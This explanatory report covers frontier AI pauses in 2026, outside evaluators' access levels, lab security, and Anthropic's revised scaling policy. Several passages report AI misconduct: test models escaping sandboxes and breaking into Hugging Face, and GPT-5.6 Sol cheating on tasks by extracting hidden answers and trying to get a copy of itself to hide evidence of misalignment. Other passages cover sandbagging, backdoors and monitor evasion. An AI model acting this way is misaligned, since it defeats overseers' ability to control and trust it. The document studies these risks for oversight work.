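# Slowing frontier AI development and opening labs to outside evaluators: what it costs in security and research time

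## Pauses, outside evaluators and security: the background

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. During 2026, researchers, politicians and some of the labs' executives pressed these companies to slow or pause their work, give outside evaluators deeper access, and protect their models and methods from theft. The pressure grew after July, when OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of what the public knows about the labs' responses comes from the labs themselves.

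In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and all the key developers would join, and it wanted the labs to use the time to develop shared safety rules overseen by independent experts. No frontier lab announced a pause in response.

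Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now favours slowing down but still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that nobody in 2023 could have made good use of the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so research on their alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend) would have taught little about dangerous systems. His verdict calls for some caution because he runs a company that the letter asked to stop. His argument also covers only alignment research. A lab could have spent six months of 2023 making its models harder to steal, which requires no advanced model, and protection against theft is one of the two main reasons he later gave for a delay at Anthropic.

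### How a lab makes a model, and where it can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that often overlap in practice. Staff first collect and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. The model then learns to predict text and other data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that staff can test it early or return to a previous version if something goes wrong.

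The lab then refines the base model, largely through reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, for instance by writing a program that works or solving a maths problem correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later stage, and from using more computing power when the model is run, rather than from larger models alone. A lab that stops only its pretraining can therefore still make its existing models considerably better.

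Once a model works well enough, the lab's own staff start using it, often before any release. During this internal deployment, the model writes code, runs experiments, and helps to train and monitor other models. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" when AI models help to build more capable successors, and "full" recursive self-improvement when no human is involved. The last stage is release, when customers usually get access through an app or an API, which lets them send requests to a model that stays on servers under the lab's control.

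A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, and 2026 supplied an example at each of these stages:

- Before pretraining: Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (an Associated Press story from 30 November) reported on the strength of Amodei's announcement.
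- During training: Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, in both cases by the company's own account.
- At internal deployment: Anthropic set itself an experimental wait of 14 days after training each new model, during which staff may not use it for research into the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.
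- At release: OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers voiced safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts.

The word "pause" means little unless it is clear which activity has stopped, because a lab can stop one and continue the others. It can withhold a model from the public but still use it to build the next one, or delay pretraining while it keeps selling the models it has. One critic noted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, the same month that pretraining of the next one should have begun. Amodei proposes pacing, a looser idea than any of these stops, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

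### What a lab guards, and from whom

The most obvious asset to protect is the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control without paying to train it. But the weights are a single digital object, so a lab can keep them on a small number of well-guarded servers.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, explains that they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that some are so compact that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal them. The study identifies 44 ways an outsider could obtain them. The experts RAND consulted rated human routes, such as a spy cultivating an employee or a researcher talking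 too freely at a conference, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

RAND also gives a rough measure of how valuable such secrets are. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress in methods is equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing power, which shows why a company with fewer chips would want another lab's secrets. The figure doesn't measure the value of one lab's secrets, though, because much of that progress was public.

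Labs also hold confidential customer data and unreleased plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the theft of user data, along with the theft of models, among the risks an auditor should examine. The plans include launch dates, test scores for unreleased models, and decisions about which research gets the chips. Some of this information could also move the share price of Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

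States have the most resources of any potential thieves, and the top two of RAND's five security levels are mainly meant to protect against them. The middle level is meant to protect against organised criminals and malicious insiders, and a company can probably reach it while still operating like an ordinary company. Rivals can acquire a lab's methods legally by hiring people who already know them.

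The labs' own AI agents are a newer addition to the list. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which weak monitoring and containment let agents evade oversight, leave their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to hold them) and break into other organisations' computers. None of these incidents involved an agent stealing its own developer's weights. Still, an agent that works inside a lab has some of an employee's access, so a lab that cannot contain its agents has a security problem as well as an alignment problem.

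### The evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or examines its safety practices. A few names recur.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do on their own. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it lives on donations and takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access to models and free use of them.
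- Redwood Research, a nonprofit also in Berkeley, studies how developers can keep a model under control even if the model works against them.
- Apollo Research, in London, tests models for scheming, that is, for the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining the behaviour of models and agents, and has traced suspicious agent activity on the open internet.
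- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for weak safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs.

Until recently, nearly all outside evaluators worked remotely, querying a model checkpoint that the lab provided through an API. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. This is usually called "employee-like access", meaning access comparable to that of the lab's own staff who do similar risk assessment or alignment work. Few organisations can do embedded evaluation. People who argue for more of it often work at one of them, which gives them an interest in the outcome but doesn't make their argument wrong. *Frontier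 AI Auditing*, for example, has co-authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce.

### Where the three demands collide

Giving evaluators access conflicts with keeping secrets because evaluators and rivals want much of the same information. For example, the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a lab's research is whatever explains the speed-up, and a competitor could use that explanation to go faster too. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. It could publish its headline finding, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had an agreed right to redact confidential material before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

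METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that much. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both of his reasons may be sincere, but they justify the same redactions, so nobody without access can tell how much each one influenced the decision.

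Pausing conflicts more directly with competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Even his company's short delay gives rivals time to catch up. He estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead unless rivals slowed down as well. Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic recognised the possible slowdown, but not that it has measured it.

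Tighter security slows day-to-day research. The main security method in the RAND study is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole of anything valuable. At the two lowest levels, this is ordinary good practice and adds little burden. At the two highest, it can mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and conversation between colleagues. Researchers make progress largely by talking to each other, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting secrets to reduce productivity more than protecting weights, because a lab cannot secure conversations the way it secures a server. Their evidence is expert judgement and a literature review, and they did not measure how many research hours are lost to a given rule.

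Security measures that protect a lab's secrets can also shut out an evaluator. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports, from Amodei's essay, that Anthropic is setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. An evaluator who wanted to know how the company trains a model on such a cluster would need an exception to the restriction, and each exception adds one more person who could leak. If a lab also limits what its own alignment researchers may see, an evaluator with employee-like access sees less too.

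### Where they help each other

The demands conflict, but meeting one sometimes makes another easier for a lab to meet. Slowing down, for example, can free engineers for security work, since in a race most of the good ones are busy making models more capable. Amodei said the purpose of delaying pretraining was mainly to gain time to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic had reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include a separate count for security.

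On-site access can also improve security. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote testing often requires a lab to expose login credentials or sensitive interfaces over the internet, where an attacker who compromises the evaluator's network could reach them. An evaluator on the premises can use a company laptop in a supervised room and carry nothing out, but will see and overhear more, including things unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, separate workspaces and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. With strong enough rules, they argue, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

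Evaluators could also confirm that a pause happened. The Tech Trenches critic points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the day it starts. The critic still believes there was some delay, because the company mentioned it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check the training schedule and what the chips were doing instead of relying on that inference. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Charnock and colleagues agree that evaluators could verify such commitments, but would leave that for later and start with how labs monitor and restrict their own agents and whether the models are aligned.

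## Testing a model remotely before its release

Most outside evaluators still work remotely, testing a new model in the days or weeks before its release. Labs negotiate each engagement separately, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. The published test reports still contain enough detail to reconstruct how the testing usually proceeds.

### From contract to publication

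The lab and the evaluator first agree on what to test and on what terms. The evaluator normally signs a non-disclosure agreement and may also accept rules of engagement, which set out what it may do with the model. The lab then gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint through an API. Towards the end of the test window, the evaluator sends the lab its preliminary findings. The lab reviews a draft, mainly for confidential material. The results then appear either in the system card (the lab's description of a new model and its test results) or in a separate report from the evaluator.

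METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. Miclchen compiled the dates from public documents with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of them, so some could be wrong.

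An evaluator's independence depends most on the company's review of its report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, before METR published it in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The two organisations had an informal understanding that the team would look only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

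### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What an evaluator can learn depends largely on how much of the model the interface exposes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs but can't see the calculations in between. A lab can still make this access fairly generous by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, and by letting the evaluator switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It can also show the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen looks much like one that doesn't know how, and confusing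 the two would be a serious error, so the evaluator needs a version without safeguards to tell them apart.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result of a black-box test depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing out what the model can do. Rare behaviour is particularly hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 answers on average, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it.

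Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view inside the model. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. From these, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer instead of waiting for it to appear. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model could do if someone misused it.

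White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal state, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result). Evaluators can use these to look for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, or for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Experiments on openly available models suggest that such methods uncover harmful behaviour that prompting misses. As of January 2026, though, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted these methods on a lab's closed model.

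### The three access levels

An evaluator needs background information and time as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by how deep the model access is and how much information and time the evaluator gets. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Background information | Time | Errors it reduces | Security risks it adds |
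|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the lab's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of filters | At least 20 working days | Mistaking a refusal for inability; missing obvious weaknesses | Misuse of an unguarded model; leaks about filters |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Tool configurations, detailed methods of the lab's own tests | At least 20 working days | Missing latent abilities; imprecise estimates | Working out the model's size and architecture; leaks of ways around safeguards |
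| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 working days | Missing backdoors, sandbagging and other hidden behaviour | Reconstructing parts of the model, possibly its weights; copying data methods |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the result. The background information lets an evaluator check the lab's claims as well as the model. At AL1, the lab might only confirm that its own tests don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. At AL3, the evaluator reads the full internal reports and transcripts and can notice, for example, that the lab reported only the results it got with the safeguards switched on.

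Some combinations of time, information and model access make little sense. An evaluator with only a few days can't read a large number of documents, and a backdoor is hard to find without access to the model's internals, even with a complete description of the training data. The levels also give too little weight to time. The text describes AL2's test windows as longer than AL1's, but the tables set the same minimum for both, so AL2's advantage comes almost entirely from deeper access.

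Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards can handle most of the remaining risk. An API keeps the weights on the lab's servers. Confidentiality agreements limit what evaluators may pass on, temporary accounts expire automatically, and logs record which files someone opened. A lab can also divide the work so that no single evaluator sees everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that attackers commonly break into organisations with stolen credentials and that leaked keys can stay valid for months, so automatic expiry is especially useful.

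A more technical safeguard is the secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that protects the data and programs inside it even from the machine's owner. In principle, an evaluator could run private tests on a private model there without either side seeing the other's material. But current versions require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools still handle very large computations poorly. For now, the case for AL2 depends mostly on APIs and contracts.

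The case for AL2 also rests on precedent. Labs have let outsiders fine-tune models, adjust sampling settings and see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of known weaknesses. These examples show that each part of AL2 is feasible, but not that any lab has given one evaluator all of it before a release. The security argument is also weaker than it could be, because AL2 includes log-probabilities, which researchers have used to work out a model's internal dimensions. This would harm a lab that regards its architecture as an algorithmic secret, though much less than losing the weights would.

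### Three recent tests

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's access was roughly AL1, since it lists neither fine-tuning nor log-probabilities among what it received. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

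The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI had supplied those scores.

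The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. AISI found it to be one of the strongest it had tested, and only the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) in the cyber domain. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test that final version, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. AISI's results were independent evidence of what the model could do, but they couldn't establish whether the safeguards would stop a customer from using those abilities.

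The shortest documented test was of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. AISI had three working days, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo decided that it would need significant time to develop new experiments, and gave no formal assessment. A reader who saw only that Anthropic had brought in Apollo could easily have assumed that Apollo had approved the model.

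### How long evaluators get

miclchen lists other test windows, mostly from system cards and evaluators' reports.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
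| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of adversarial testing |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days |

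Many labs never disclose how long a test lasted, so these figures may not be typical, but they do show that 20 working days is unusual. GPT-5 came closest. There were 20 weekdays from METR's first checkpoint to the release, but it isn't clear that METR had access throughout, and METR had delivered its preliminary results by 1 August.

An evaluator can run its existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in a week or two. Designing a test for unfamiliar behaviour, or repeating one that failed for technical reasons, usually takes longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rarely deceived in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Finding out whether it behaves as well when it doesn't think it is being tested means designing further experiments.

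Giving evaluators more time also means that lab staff must supervise them for longer, and it may delay the release. The lab may keep changing the model during the test, so a finding about the first week's checkpoint may not hold for the released version. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the evaluator of GPT-5.5's safeguards likewise couldn't check the final version.

### Government testing agreements

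Some of the deepest remote access goes to government institutes. CAISI's agreements let it test models before and after release, and labs frequently send it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. CAISI signed new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

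The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other parts of government join. Officials can therefore examine threats that a lab could not discuss with a nonprofit, but the public can't check the results of a classified test.

AISI has its own voluntary arrangements. It describes continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI described some hacking tests that AISI ran with a model's classifiers disabled and a live internet connection. AISI explained that it allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too.

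### Levels of assurance and legal requirements

Access levels describe a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for rating how much confidence to place in an audit of a company's safety and security practices.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor tests it through an API, sees some non-public information and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes at least several months and adds grey-box access and interviews across several departments. The auditor also sees records of how the company allocates its computing power and unredacted safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead). The auditor repeats some of the lab's own tests to check that staff ran them as described,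 and looks for statistical signatures that show whether customers are getting the audited model. At AAL-3, auditors oversee the company for several years, with white-box access and the authority to investigate any area of concern. At AAL-4, auditors continuously check for deliberate deception and fully understand the company's systems, computing hardware and governance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if labs and auditors invested in ways to protect intellectual property. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud by the lab.

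Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Under this wording, a lab could argue that a shorter test was enough in a particular case, so AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 don't prove a breach.

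The Code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum a signatory must provide. Regulators could read the Code differently, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice won't necessarily be enough to comply.

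Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. Unlike the EU's external evaluators, who examine the model, the Illinois auditor examines the company's conduct, which is much harder to do through an API.

### What a remote test cannot see

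A remote evaluator sees how a model performs the evaluator's tasks in a test environment. In internal deployment, the same model may have tools and permissions that no customer has. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly find a lab's flagship product well controlled and still miss a riskier internal version. A lab could in principle build a copy of its internal setup for outsiders, but Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, note that a remote evaluator would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the original changes constantly. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this information is self-reported.

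Remote testing also reveals little about whether a lab would notice its own models misbehaving. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved quite openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had told METR about them, which suggested that it would probably catch worse tendencies too. This reassurance depended on OpenAI's willingness to share the incidents. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, it might be better behaved or just better at evading the monitors. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

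AISI has tested the internal monitors of some frontier labs, so this kind of scrutiny isn't limited to METR's onsite reviews. Protection against theft is harder to observe from outside. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lab can guard its public API well while leaving its weight storage or internal code repositories much more exposed. An evaluator who tests the model through that API learns almost nothing about how secure the weights and code are.

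A remote evaluator also cannot tell whether a lab follows its own rules. A test can show that a model has dangerous abilities, but not whether the lab then applied the restrictions its policy requires, or who made an exception. To check this, an auditor would need release checklists, records of decisions and escalated concerns, and interviews with the staff involved.

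## The case for and against one lab slowing down alone

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too dangerous for its existing safety measures. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a lab that stops alone may leave the world less safe. By September 2026, its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

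### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic based its 2023 policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Each level had its own requirements for storing a model securely and letting people use it.

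Anthropic planned to test for the next level each time a model's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger slightly below the capabilities that worried it, and aimed to leave enough buffer for training to continue safely while staff ran them. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and to keep serving customers with its existing models during one.

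Anthropic's pledge to pause did not allow it to continue because of ordinary competition. The company foresaw an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It also advertised the pledge in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

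The exception later grew, a change that Williams and Freund trace to the policy's second version, from October 2024, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Under the last version before the rewrite, from May 2025, Anthropic would still have paused pretraining if a new model was at least as capable as one whose security requirements the company couldn't yet meet. But a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The reasoning that ended the promise in 2026 had therefore been in the policy for sixteen months, and it contradicted the footnote from 2023.

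### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever happens. Security that could stop most state-backed thieves, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding public goals.

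Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
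- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no other lab is close. It would also need to know a great deal about its competitors' safeguards to be sure they were all adequate. If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

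Competition wasn't the company's only reason. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the unclear evidence and a political climate hostile to regulation made them hard to persuade.

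It also doubted that one company could meet the highest security requirements. RAND had described the top of its five security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such measures were ready could have meant pausing for several years.

Anthropic was blunter with the press. Firstpost reports that it told *Business Insider* the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both recently suggested that no company could slow development by itself without help from regulators.

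Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but called such assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required the company to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, a much smaller burden than a pause. The timing therefore doesn't show that Anthropic dropped its promise in order to avoid an imminent pause.

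### Whether the promise ever bound the company

Critics concluded that voluntary pauses were over, and Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi wrote that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. thezvi regarded the change as the end of Anthropic's experiment in governing itself.

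Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that employees had said exactly that more than a dozen times and had invited the commenter to hold the company to it. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but the commenter's account is consistent with how Anthropic described the policy to the British in 2023.

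Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its promise, but later viewed the decision more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it couldn't make its models safe enough in time. It could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and try to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small, or drop the promise openly. The third seemed best to them. They had never thought a pause likely, and the company had not weakened any protection already in place. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

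But they also saw a loss. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because the company would have given something up. A report in which a company admits that the risk is unacceptable, then justifies releasing the model anyway, won't cause the same alarm. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might now weaken theirs without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still does much of the evaluation of its own work, since outside review of a Risk Report was compulsory only in narrow circumstances. In April it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on policy changes, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

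The critics are right that Anthropic made the promise sound firmer than it was, and its defenders are right that the escape clause had already weakened it. OpenAI and Anthropic both still suspended some training voluntarily later in 2026, and Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model. But Anthropic dropped its advance commitment, so employees and investors no longer know beforehand when the company would have to stop. Its executives now decide whether to stop once a problem arises, which is also when they have the most to lose by stopping.

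### Testing the argument against a lone pause

Anthropic's case against pausing alone has three premises:

- Rivals will continue if one lab stops.
- The lead will then pass to developers with weaker protections, who will set the pace.
- The lab that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence how governments and other companies handle AI.

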